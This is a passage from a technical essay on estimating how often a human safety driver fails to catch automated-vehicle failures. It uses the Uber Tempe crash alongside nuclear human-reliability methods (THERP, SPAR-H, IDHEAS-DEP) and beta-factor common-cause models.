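A closed-course test measures the same thing, but its designers choose the time windows. Suppose the invented supervisor's tests allowed three seconds, and the supervisor needed longer 1 time in 10. If a third of real failures allow only 1.5 seconds, and the supervisor is too slow for 7 in 10 of those, c rises to 0.3 even though the supervisor is no less alert or skilled.

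If the automation leaves the supervisor too little time to respond, by holding its course until late or by delaying an alarm, the supervisor's failure is part of a cascade. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, the sudden hazard is a common cause because it leaves both the supervisor and the software too little time.

A warning does not help much if the supervisor has almost no time left to respond. CleanTechnica (2026) quotes NHTSA's finding that, in crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash." The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more information about a possible failure to alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond." For comparison, Bloomfield and colleagues cite research suggesting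 that drivers can take over comfortably when they have 8 to 10 seconds.

In Tempe, the design delayed the first alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 12 feet away and the warning was useless. But the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond in time.

But an attentive supervisor may act later than an attentive driver. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had mislabeled something. A supervisor following that rule would have spent part of the 2 to 4 seconds waiting to see whether the SUV would brake. The SUV had begun to slow slightly for a planned right turn, which could have looked like the start of a response. We can only guess how long the wait would have been, because the safety driver was looking at her phone.

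### Attention after a long run of good driving

When an automated vehicle rarely needs help, Bloomfield and colleagues expect its safety driver to find it harder to watch closely and easier to dismiss signs of danger as probably false alarms, based on experience. The driver may also intervene with a poor grasp of what is happening around the vehicle. Monkhouse, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, observes that people are worse at monitoring a task than at doing it, so automation gives them the job they are less suited to.

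This link begins with the automation's success, so it is neither a common cause nor a cascade. It affects every mile, not only those on which the automation fails. If a researcher could measure the supervisor's miss probability in the state that success produces, without changing that state, this link alone would create no gap between p_M and c. The product is wrong here because p_M describes a more alert person. For example, a supervisor might miss 1 failure in 10 while watching and 9 in 10 while using a phone. If the supervisor uses the phone for a third of the trip, c is about 0.37.

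The dependence can also begin with the driver. Monkhouse notes that a driver who needs a lane-keeping system to correct the steering has probably already lost track of the situation. If the system fails at that moment, the driver will, on average, be less alert than if it had failed on a random mile.

The safety driver in Tempe was distracted. While the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The NTSB found that this distraction was the probable cause of the crash and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails.

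It is less certain that the automation's good driving led to her distraction. She had completed the route 73 times with the automation on, so she could have become complacent. But investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed earlier video of her, so there was no evidence of whether she had once been more attentive. The cabin video shows her putting the phone in place about 15 minutes before she set out. Months of uneventful trips may have persuaded her that this was safe, or she might have done the same in her first week. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber identified 18 safety drivers who had broken its phone policy, although it rarely checked.

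### Protections removed because someone else would cover

The first four links operate in the vehicle, but this one starts with a company's decisions. The company assumes that the supervisor will handle emergencies, so it limits or switches off an automatic protection. It may also assume that better tools have made supervision easier, and so assign fewer people to it. The supervisor then has less help and faces failures that the automatic protection used to absorb. These decisions weaken both channels before either has failed, which makes them a common cause, though a less direct one than ISO's definition describes.

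When a company removes a safeguard, the effect on the calculation depends on which one it removes. If the analyst counts automatic emergency braking as part of the automation, switching it off raises p_A, because more mistakes now lead to a crash unless the supervisor acts. Removing a collision warning or a second observer raises c. A p_M measured before these changes does not reflect them.

Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory collision warning and automatic emergency braking. *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, confirms that neither was active at the time of the crash. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with both systems on. In the simulations, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and braking began 1.4 seconds before it. Even with no response from the driver, the SUV avoided her in 17 variations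 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the outcome and assumed ideal sensors. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, replicated the crash on a closed course, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The second protection was another operator in the passenger seat of Uber's test vehicles, who followed the vehicle's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. In the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave the operator's work to the safety driver, after fitting a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. The NTSB treated this as a loss of redundancy, since the second operator could have spotted a hazard and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. The change also gave the driver a reason to look away from the road, although she was not using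 the tablet when the SUV hit Herzberg.

If the hypothetical supervisor's c is 0.4 and a colleague catches half of the failures the supervisor misses, c for the pair is 0.2. The colleague might help less than that, because both people face the same glare and get used to the same vehicle driving well, and because a colleague reading a laptop isn't watching the road. The colleague might also help more, if having someone beside them discourages safety drivers from streaming television shows. We can't tell from the Tempe record how much protection the second operator would have provided.

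It does establish that Uber removed these protections and that its emergency design relied on the safety driver. That trust was the motive is partly an inference. According to Volvo and Uber, the factory systems were off because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and because the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. These obstacles were real, but Uber resolved both before it resumed testing nine months later. Uber said it changed the staffing to run more vehicles. Robert Sumwalt, the safety board's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions," as reported in The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

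### Different failures, different remedies

Two vehicles can both have a c of 0.4 but need different fixes. If one supervisor misses failures only when the sun is low, keeping the vehicle off the road at those times could prevent every miss, while a camera that checks for phone use would prevent none. The same driving restriction would help little if the other supervisor misses failures because of a phone.

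Uber made several kinds of changes after the crash. It rewrote the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It ended the one-second suppression of braking. It cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour, which gives a supervisor more time to respond to a hazard at the same distance. It added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. Uber also restored the second operator and kept Volvo's own braking switched on. Some of these changes mainly reduce p_A and others mainly reduce c, and a developer could not have chosen among them from the value of c alone.

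An analyst also cannot divide c into five shares that add up. An attentive safety driver would probably have been enough to prevent the Tempe crash, and so, according to the simulation, would the factory braking. Both would be credited with preventing the same death, so adding the benefits of separate remedies counts some prevented crashes twice.

Even a rise in c can be misleading, because c can rise when the supervisor has not changed. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that developers tend to correct the failures that safety drivers notice, leaving the ones that are harder to catch. Suppose the invented vehicle has 100 failures in a million miles, and the supervisor catches 60 and misses 40. The developer then fixes 50 of the 60 that were caught. The vehicle now has 50 failures, and the supervisor still misses 40 of them, so c has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 although the number of unprotected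 failures is the same.

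## How do the dependence levels of human reliability analysis apply to a supervisor?

Real automation failures are the best evidence about c, but a developer usually needs an estimate before the vehicle has had many of them. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem. They could estimate how often an operator forgets to reopen a valve after maintenance, but they had few records of how often someone who forgets one valve also forgets the next. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) includes a rule for estimating how often the second error follows the first. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the rule in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The final edition appeared in 1983.

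In one of Swain and Guttmann's examples, an operator forgets a valve 1 time in 100. If forgetting one valve did not affect the chance of forgetting another, the operator would forget both 1 time in 10,000. But if the valves are side by side, an operator who forgets one is sure to forget the other, and so forgets both 1 time in 100. They preferred to take such conditional probabilities from data, and offered the rule to analysts who had no data.

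### Five levels and one equation

The rule sorts dependence into five levels, which Swain and Guttmann illustrate with a tax return. Dependence is high when someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same way. Adding the column from the bottom up the second time makes dependence low, though not zero, because a 3 that looks like an 8 can be misread both times. Someone who waits a day and starts again has roughly zero dependence in the arithmetic, but will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way twice. Dependence is complete when a tax firm receives a false but believable record of expenses, since the firm has no way to catch the error. Moderate dependence is for cases where neither low nor high seems right.

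Let N be the probability of an error on the second task considered alone. For a supervisor, this is p_M. THERP gives the following probabilities for a second error after a first:

| Dependence level | Probability of the second error | Weight a |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 1/20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 1/7 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 1/2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five into one equation with a varying weight:

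c = a + (1 − a)N

The weight a, which is unrelated to the a(s) used earlier for scene types, is the fraction of the distance from N to 1 that dependence adds. Suppose 1 automation failure in 20 comes with glare that blinds the supervisor, and in the other 19 the supervisor is as capable as in the staged tests. Then c has the low-dependence value. Beta-factor models divide failures in a similar way.

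### What the levels do to the invented vehicle

The next table applies the equation to the invented supervisor and to a much better one who misses 1 staged failure in 1,000. The automation's failure rate is the same for both.

| Dependence level | c if p_M = 0.1 | Miles between unprotected failures | c if p_M = 0.001 | Miles between unprotected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 10,000,000 |
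| Low | 0.145 | 69,000 | 0.051 | 196,000 |
| Moderate | 0.229 | 44,000 | 0.144 | 70,000 |
| High | 0.55 | 18,000 | 0.501 | 20,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Moving from zero to low dependence shortens the interval by about a third for the ordinary supervisor and by a factor of about 50 for the excellent one. Even low dependence keeps c above 1 in 20, however well the supervisor does in tests. A hundredfold improvement in the test score therefore lengthens the interval less than threefold under low dependence and by about a tenth under high dependence.

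Swain and Guttmann wanted this effect because they distrusted very small human error probabilities. If a person makes each of two errors with probability 0.003, the probability of both is 0.000009 under independence, which they considered unbelievably low for most human actions. Assuming low dependence raises the joint probability to about 0.00016.

Rounding to one of five levels can make the prediction much less accurate. In the two-scene example, where some miles were harder for both channels, c was 0.35. That corresponds to a weight of 0.28, about halfway between moderate and high. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to choose the higher level when in doubt. In this example, the higher level would predict 55 missed failures in a million miles and the lower level 23, compared with 35 without rounding.

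The equation also cannot produce a c below p_M, so no THERP level covers automation failures that are easier to catch than staged ones. Swain and Guttmann left out this case, called negative dependence, because they thought it was rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a power plant.

### Minimum values for joint errors

Some analysts do not accept a joint human error probability below a fixed minimum, even when the calculation gives a lower value. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, trace the practice to guidance suggesting that the human errors in one accident sequence should not have a combined probability below about 0.00001 without a justification. The guidance gave the example of a heart attack, a random event that analyses usually omit. Some later documents lowered the minimum to 0.000001. Presley and colleagues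 think the original figure may have been meant to prompt analysts to look for overlooked dependence, but many treated it as an absolute limit.

A minimum keeps software from discarding important accident sequences when it drops the least probable ones. The minimum also allows for influences such as a poor safety culture, which the methods do not fully model. Presley and colleagues share these concerns but object to applying a minimum everywhere, because it can give a sequence with five chances to recover the same value as one with two, and because it doesn't show what to improve at a plant.

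The minimum can also count one cause twice. Suppose two combinations of errors can follow the same initial fault, and the only realistic cause of either is an operator's heart attack, with a probability of 0.00001. Assigning the minimum to both combinations doubles the calculated risk, although a single heart attack would produce both.

These minimums apply to several human errors in one sequence, so they do not directly cover a lone supervisor. The invented vehicle's independence product is also 0.00001, but only by coincidence, because it includes the machine's failure rate and is measured per mile. An analyst could still reasonably set a minimum for c, since staged tests seldom include a supervisor who is ill or asleep. An event as rare as 1 in 100,000 would not noticeably change the miss rate of a supervisor who misses 1 failure in 10. Falling asleep is a more serious possibility, and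 the minimum would have to reflect how often it happens.

### Where the weights came from

Swain and Guttmann called their weights interim values and considered several alternatives. An earlier reactor study, WASH-1400, had used a geometric mean for moderate dependence, which makes c the square root of N when the first error has happened. Swain and Guttmann rejected another scheme, which put low, moderate and high dependence at about one-quarter, one-half and three-quarters of the distance from N to 1, because the step from zero to low dependence was too large. For the invented supervisor, "moderate" would mean a c of 0.32 under the geometric mean, 0.55 under the evenly spaced scheme, and 0.23 under the scheme they adopted.

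According to Yang and Park, the weights had no documented technical basis, and analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The 1980 draft does give a reason, which is that the weights produced believable answers for the usual range of tasks in nuclear plants. Experienced analysts made that judgment, and it may not apply to people supervising cars.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weight from experiments. Let w be the number of trials in which a participant failed the first action, m the number in which the participant failed both, and k the probability of failing the second action without any dependence. Since m/w estimates the conditional probability, solving the equation for the weight gives

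a = (m − wk) / [w(1 − k)]

The paper sets negative results to zero. Its data came from student operators who raised a simulated reactor's power from 2 to 50 percent. The study used students because professionals rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. The paper tabulates eight pairs of actions, with 12 to 16 trials per pair and a different participant in each trial. The estimated weights range from about 20 to 100 percent, all above THERP's value for moderate dependence.

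The estimates in this range are based on very small counts. Six of the eight pairs had one joint failure, and the other two had two. One of the 100 percent estimates comes from a single participant who failed the first action and then the second. The lowest estimate comes from one joint failure among five first failures, and an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 0.5 to 72 percent. Every pair in the table also had at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have had an estimated weight of zero, so the table is weak evidence about typical dependence.

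Yang and Park could not measure an error rate free of dependence, so they took k = 0.001 from another method. But the students failed the first actions in these pairs between 6 and 33 percent of the time. If their true k for the second action was 0.1, the lowest weight would fall from 20 to 11 percent, and if it was 0.2, to zero. Some of the apparent dependence may therefore reflect students making more errors than the assumed k allows.

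Some of the rates also seem to come from different sets of trials. For one pair, a first-failure rate of 0.25 in 15 trials would mean 3.75 failures, which is impossible. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary and plan to add data and refine k.

A vehicle developer could use the same estimator, with automation failures as w, unprotected failures as m and p_M as k. If the invented vehicle had 30 automation failures and the supervisor missed 10, the weight would be 0.26. But m/w gives c directly, as 0.33. The weight is useful only if it stays the same when p_M changes, because the developer could then apply it to another supervisor.

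The two-scene example gives little reason to expect this. Halving the miss probability on hard miles hardly changes p_M but lowers the weight from 0.28 to 0.11. Training the supervisor to miss nothing on ordinary miles instead raises the weight slightly, to 0.30. A weight estimated for one group of supervisors could therefore be wrong for another, even in the same vehicle on the same roads.

### Crew, time, location and cues

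Swain and Guttmann offer guidelines for choosing a level, but no fixed rules. Dependence tends to rise when two tasks are close together in space or time, when they serve related functions, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. A later method, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), keeps THERP's five levels. The analyst uses a table to choose among them, based on whether the two actions involve the same crew, happen close together in time and take place in the same location, and whether the crew receives additional cues between them.

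*Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA* (Whaley, Boring et al., 2007) reproduces the SPAR-H table, in which dependence is complete if the crew and location are the same and the actions are close in time, and moderate if only the crew differs. An automation failure and a safety driver's response happen in the same vehicle within seconds, so the level depends on whether the automation and the driver count as the same crew. They operate the vehicle together, which suggests that they do (c = 1), but they are very different kinds of operator, which suggests that they don't (c = 0.229). The crew distinction was meant for people, and the choice between these two readings changes the interval between unprotected failures from 10,000 miles to 44,000.

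Whaley and colleagues warn against following the table rigidly. Two actions by the same people in the same place can be independent if the tasks are unrelated, and actions by different people far apart in time can be dependent. They argue that dependence comes mainly from a mindset that carries over from one action to the next. On this view, a second checker who shares the operator's mistaken understanding is not independent of the operator.

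Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, add that THERP was designed for small steps, such as pressing buttons and turning switches, where dependence is usual. SPAR-H deals with whole human failure events, each made up of many steps. They consider dependence between these events exceptional and ask analysts to find a compelling reason before assuming it. Failing to rescue a vehicle is a whole event in this sense, so an analyst following their advice would start by assuming zero dependence. But their examples of compelling reasons include missing or misleading feedback and masked symptoms, all of which can occur in a silent failure.

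They also advise against adjusting for dependence twice. If an analyst has already raised an error probability to allow for stress or lack of time, the dependence level should cover only the remaining dependence. For the invented vehicle, sorting miles into ordinary and hard ones already gives a c of 0.35. Adding low dependence within each scene type for effects that the sorting missed raises c to 0.38. Adding high dependence would raise it to 0.68, but an analyst would need a good reason to think that so much dependence remained after the sorting.

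### When a machine fails first

THERP's equations describe how one human error affects another. Swain and Guttmann recognize that a person's reaction to a system event can also depend on that event, but in their worked example of three valves they assume zero dependence between equipment failures and human errors. Whaley and Kelly's definition of dependence explicitly allows the first event to be a hardware failure, although the SPAR-H table still includes whether the same crew is involved as a factor.

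Work on automated vehicles has used other tools from the same field. *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) uses event sequence diagrams and fault trees to study a fleet of Level 4 vehicles without safety drivers. The University of California, Los Angeles group imagines a fleet center whose remote operators cannot steer the vehicles but can send waypoints or help a failing vehicle reach a safe stop. An event sequence diagram starts from one event, such as a vehicle fault, and branches at each later success or failure. To quantify the diagram, an analyst needs the probability of each branch given everything before it. The branch where the operator fails to help after the automation has failed has probability c.

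The diagram shows where c belongs but not its value. Using a THERP level for c is an analogy, since the levels were chosen for one person's error following another's. A last-second rescue is also far from the routine, rule-based work to which Swain and Guttmann were most confident applying their models. They called applications to unusual operations "highly speculative."

The analogy is strongest where dependence comes from a mindset. Whaley and Kelly draw on research suggesting that people interpret new information through their existing understanding of a situation, and change that understanding only when the information conflicts with it strongly enough. In the same way, a supervisor can keep believing that the car is handling the road well after it fails silently, even though the failure is a machine's rather than a person's.

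Whaley and colleagues describe an informal rule from nuclear work that an earlier task cannot affect an operator who does not know about it, unless the operator should have known that an action was needed. Without that exception, the rule could mislead an analyst into treating every silent failure as independent because the supervisor did not know it had happened. Supervisors are there to notice such failures, so the exception covers most of the cases that matter.

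New information can remove the dependence between two errors, but only if it arrives in time. Whaley and Kelly describe an incident at a shut-down nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and about 2,000 gallons of reactor coolant escaped. The operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes. In a hypothetical version, they fail to recognize the leak and then have 70 minutes to add water before the core is damaged. Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence between failing to recognize the leak and failing to add water, because pumps would begin to malfunction and alarms would sound, forcing the operators to reconsider. Counting the last-moment alert in the Tempe crash as an additional cue would treat an alarm that came too late to be useful like one that allowed an hour to respond.

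### Inspectors and second operators

The closest human precedent for a supervisor is someone who checks another person's work. In one of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician tests a backup diesel generator every Monday and forgets to put it back online 1 time in 100. An inspector checks the generator immediately afterward and misses the error 1 time in 10. The generator therefore stays offline after 1 test in 1,000. If someone checks it again four days later and misses the error 1 time in 20, the average fraction of time the generator is offline because of this error falls from 0.001 to about 0.0006.

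The inspector's 0.1 is already a conditional probability, the chance that the inspector misses an error the technician has made. Swain and Guttmann say that the corresponding estimate in the WASH-1400 analysis included the dependence between operator and inspector. Applying a dependence level to raise such a figure would count the dependence twice.

Using the inspector's figure as c for a driver would also be a mistake, even though it matches the invented supervisor's p_M. The inspector follows a written procedure that specifies when to look, and the generator stays offline during the inspection. A supervisor has no such prompt and may have only a second or two.

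Another of their examples shows how much the miss probability can depend on how visible a fault is. A technician sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three sensors. If the setup error is small, Swain and Guttmann estimate a 1 in 10 chance that the technician will miscalibrate all three. If it is large, the odd readings should raise suspicion, and the estimate falls to 1 in 1,000. They set these values by direct judgment because the dependence levels did not fit the case. A supervisor's chances of missing a gentle drift and a violent swerve may differ just as much, and a single dependence level for all automation failures would hide the difference.

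THERP fits a test vehicle better when a second person is aboard, because the analyst can then relate one person's miss to the other's. Suppose the automation fails 100 times and the safety driver misses 40 of the failures. Working alone, the second operator would miss 1 in 5 of those 40. If the two people are independent, both miss 8 failures. Moderate dependence raises this to about 13, and high dependence to 24.

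SPAR-H has a rule for such cases that requires at least moderate dependence for the third error in a series of checks and at least high dependence for the fourth. If the automation's failure counts as the first error, the second operator's miss is the third. Whaley and Kelly restrict the rule to checkers who stand over an operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator could make their errors dependent, as when they know and trust each other. A colleague in the passenger seat nearly fits this description. But counting a machine's failure as the first error is again an analogy. Analysts can also set the rule aside if they have a compelling reason and document it.

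### Replacing levels with changes of context

In the US nuclear regulator's newer method, the analyst starts by identifying what the first failure changes. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes three steps. In the first, the analyst looks for relationships between two human failure events: shared functions or systems, closeness in time, shared personnel, a common location or common procedures. If this step shows that the events are independent or completely dependent, the analysis ends.

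Otherwise, the analyst begins a screening step by identifying ways the first failure could make the second more likely. The analyst discards those that do not apply and gives each remaining one a low, medium or high impact, with a corresponding probability. In a more detailed third step, the analyst recalculates the second error's probability under the changed conditions, such as less time, an extra task or a misleading picture of the situation.

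The screening step has the same algebra as THERP. It combines the second error's original probability with the impacts by a probabilistic sum, which is 1 minus the product of the chances that each cause does not produce an error. With one impact of size a, this gives

c = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − N) = a + (1 − a)N

The difference is that the weight now comes from named causes. For the invented supervisor, suppose a missing warning has an impact of 0.1 and a short time to respond has an impact of 0.2. These values are made up for illustration. Then

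c = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.352

The result is almost the same as in the two-scene example, but here the analyst can calculate the effect of each remedy. If driving more slowly gave the supervisor enough time, the 0.2 impact would disappear and c would fall to 0.19. Restoring the warning alone would lower c to 0.28. A single THERP level would not show which change helps more.

Kichline and colleagues limit the method to pairs of human failure events, including cases where human actions cause the initial event, and to dependence that makes the second error more likely. It therefore does not cover a machine failing first. An analyst could still apply its questions to a supervisor, since an automation failure can reduce the time available or remove a warning, but the impact values would have to come from tests in vehicles. These tests could stage the same hazard with and without a warning, or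 with three seconds to respond and then with one, and compare how often supervisors miss it.

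## Can a beta-factor model describe a human and a machine?

Engineers of redundant hardware also describe dependence as a mixture of shared and separate failures. Their simplest tool is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in the nuclear industry in the mid-1970s. It is still the default in international standards, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). The model is attractive for a supervised vehicle because it adds only one number to the calculation, and it can work there. However, an analyst who copies the usual hardware formulas may get a joint failure probability larger than the failure probability of the automation alone.

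### Two identical channels

Take two identical gas detectors in one room, either of which can raise the alarm alone. Let Q be the probability that a detector fails to respond to a leak. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of each detector's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other. Shared failures then have probability βQ, and each detector fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)Q. The room is unprotected if a shared cause strikes or if both detectors fail separately:

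P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The table applies this to detectors of three qualities, all with a β of 5 percent.

| Q for each detector | Independence product | Shared term | Separate term | Both fail | Share due to shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.00009 | 0.00059 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 0.0000009 | 0.000051 | 98% |

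As each detector's failure probability Q falls, the shared term soon dominates because it shrinks in proportion to Q, while the separate term shrinks in proportion to Q². Replacing detectors that fail 1 time in 100 with ones that fail 1 time in 1,000 cuts the pair's failure probability by a factor of about 12. If the detectors failed independently, the factor would be 100.

Real detectors can fail silently and stay broken until the next test. For this case Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give a formula that averages over the time between tests. If hidden faults arise at rate λ and technicians test every τ hours, the average joint failure probability is about

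((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With λτ = 0.02, each detector is unavailable 1 percent of the time on average, as in the middle row of the table. The shared term is still 0.0005, but the separate term rises from 0.00009 to 0.00012 because both detectors are most likely to be broken just before a test. This gives their failures a positive covariance over time even without a shared cause. A supervisor who tires toward dusk, when the cameras also work less well, would add a similar covariance.

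Rausand and Lundteigen also work out the formula for three detectors of which two must function, and the shared term is the same. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, so adding channels does not reduce that term. Under a strict beta-factor model, a second operator in a test vehicle would therefore provide no protection against failures with a shared cause.

### Scoring beta from a checklist

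Few developers have enough failure records to estimate β directly. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in all industries, offers a checklist instead. Rausand and Lundteigen sort its 37 yes-or-no questions by subject:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Separation of the channels | 5 |
| Diversity and redundancy | 9 |
| Complexity, maturity and experience with the design | 6 |
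| Analysis and feedback from failure data | 3 |
| Procedures and human interface | 8 |
| Competence, training and safety culture | 2 |
| Control of the environment | 3 |
| Environmental testing | 1 |

Each yes adds points in two columns. The analyst totals the points and looks up β in a table, where it ranges from 0.5 to 5 percent for logic solvers (the computers that decide whether to act) and from 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. A second formula gives one column extra weight and produces a separate β for failures that automatic self-tests detect. *Diverse redundancy used in SIS technology to achieve higher safety integrity*, a paper by Ramirez from the equipment maker ABB, cites the standard's own example, in which β is 2 percent for two logic solvers of different design and 5 percent for two identical ones.

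Rausand and Lundteigen list several complaints about the method: even designers find some of the questions ambiguous, the standard does not explain the scores, and improving one or two answers may leave β unchanged. Humphreys's older checklist, from 1987, responds to smaller improvements. An analyst grades eight factors from a to e, adds the scores and divides by 50,000 to get β, which ranges from 0.001 with the best grades throughout to 0.30 with the worst. Training alone contributes between 0.0001 and 0.03.

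Ten of the 37 questions in IEC 61508 concern people, mainly those who could damage both channels at once, such as a technician who miscalibrates two sensors in one visit. None of the questions' eight subjects covers a person who is one of the channels.

### Which probability does beta multiply?

When the channels are identical, it makes no difference whose failure probability β multiplies. In the invented vehicle it matters a great deal, because the supervisor's 0.1 is a thousand times the automation's 0.0001. Engineers have several conventions for unlike channels. With β = 0.1, they give the following results:

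| β multiplies | Value | Joint failure probability per mile | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller probability | 0.0001 | 0.000019 | 0.19 |
| The geometric mean | 0.0032 | 0.00032 | 3.2 |
| The larger probability | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |

The geometric mean of the two failure probabilities is the square root of their product. Rausand and Lundteigen describe using it in place of every channel's failure rate in a group of different gas detectors. Ramirez gives a formula that adds β times the worst channel's failure probability to the independence product. Both conventions give impossible results for the invented vehicle. In a million miles, the geometric mean gives 320 joint failures and Ramirez's formula gives about 10,000, but the automation fails only 100 times.

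These conventions were not meant for channels with such different failure rates. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the geometric mean may be unrealistic unless the rates are of the same order of magnitude. For two detectors with failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 and a β of 5 percent, the shared term is 0.0005 if β is applied to the smaller probability, 0.0007 if it is applied to the geometric mean, and 0.001 if it is applied to the larger. An engineer could defend any of the three, and the highest is the most cautious. With a β of 10 percent, using the larger probability gives impossible answers once one channel fails about 10 times as often as the other, and using the geometric mean does so at about 100 times.

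A smaller β can produce a joint probability that is possible but still misleading. At 2 percent, the standard's example value for diverse logic solvers, the geometric mean gives the invented vehicle a joint probability of 0.000073. That is below p_A, so it is possible, but it implies that the supervisor misses 73 percent of automation failures, which is much more dependence than a reader would expect from a β of 2 percent.

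The geometric mean also depends on the unit of driving. If one trial is a 100-mile trip instead of a mile, p_A becomes about 0.01, while p_M stays at 0.1 because it is a probability per failure. With β back at 10 percent, the convention gives a c of about 0.40 instead of 3.2, although nothing about the vehicle or the supervisor has changed. Applying β to the automation's probability instead gives a c of 0.19 for either unit.

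Only the first convention survives, because a shared failure is by definition a failure of both channels and cannot happen more often than the rarer one. In a million miles, β = 0.1 attributes 10 of the automation's 100 failures to causes that also defeat the supervisor. The same 10 events are a tiny part of the supervisor's lapses. On about 100,000 of those miles the supervisor would have missed a failure if one had occurred, so the shared fraction is 10 percent for the automation and 0.01 percent for the supervisor. For a supervised vehicle, then, β should mean the fraction of automation failures whose cause also makes the supervisor miss. This gives

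c ≈ β + (1 − β)p_M

### The same mixture as THERP

The beta-factor equation is THERP's equation with β in place of the weight a. In both, a fraction of first failures is always accompanied by the second failure, and the rest are independent of it. THERP's low, moderate and high dependence levels therefore correspond to β values of 5, 14 and 50 percent.

The two models differ slightly when the channels are identical. In the beta-factor model, Q is a channel's total failure probability, so the analyst subtracts the shared part from both channels before multiplying. In THERP, N is the probability of the second error without any dependence, so there is nothing to subtract from it. Dividing the joint probability for identical channels by Q gives β + (1 − β)²Q, and THERP has a single factor of (1 − β) in the same place. The difference is β(1 − β)Q, which is never more than a quarter of Q:

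| Dependence level | Equivalent β | THERP, N = 0.1 | Identical channels, Q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 0.145 | 0.140 |
| Moderate | 14% | 0.229 | 0.216 |
| High | 50% | 0.550 | 0.525 |

This difference is negligible for the invented vehicle. With β = 0.1, shared failures account for only 0.00001 of the supervisor's 0.1 failure probability, and subtracting them changes c from 0.19 to 0.18999.

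Typical values for humans and hardware differ much more than the formulas do. The IEC 61508 range stops at 10 percent, between Swain and Guttmann's low and moderate dependence levels. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* labels a β of 5 percent realistic, 20 percent poorly separated and 50 percent stressed, so Swain and Guttmann's high dependence is an extreme case for hardware. The difference is reasonable because they were often describing one person doing two similar things in a row, which engineers would not call redundancy.

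If an analyst took β for the invented supervisor from the standard's checklist, c could not exceed 0.19, whatever the answers. In the two-scene example, c was 0.35, which corresponds to a β of 0.28. Humphreys' checklist gives that value only if every factor gets nearly the worst grade, although the supervisor in the example was not badly trained or careless.

### Objections to a beta for people

An analyst cannot tell from β alone which of several causes produced the dependence. Hardware engineers have the same problem, and they usually model the causes they can name and keep β for the rest. In Rausand and Lundteigen's example, solids can plug the pipe that feeds two pressure sensors, or a technician can miscalibrate both, and each event appears separately in the fault tree. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control systems in nuclear plants, assigns a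 separate β to each group of components with a shared weakness and adds up their contributions. If 4 percent of the invented vehicle's failures came with glare that blinds the supervisor, and 6 percent with hazards too sudden for anyone to react to, the total would still be 10 percent, but the analyst could see that protecting the supervisor from glare would lower c from 0.19 to about 0.15.

IEC 61508 uses separate β values for undetected and detected failures, and a vehicle model could likewise use one β for silent failures and another for failures with a warning. If 60 of every 100 failures were silent with a β of 30 percent, and the other 40 had a β of 5 percent, 20 of the 100 would have a shared cause. The supervisor would miss those and 8 of the remaining 80, for a c of 0.28. The reason for the split in hardware is that a self-test can catch the first channel's fault before the second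 channel fails, whereas in a car the warning helps the supervisor act.

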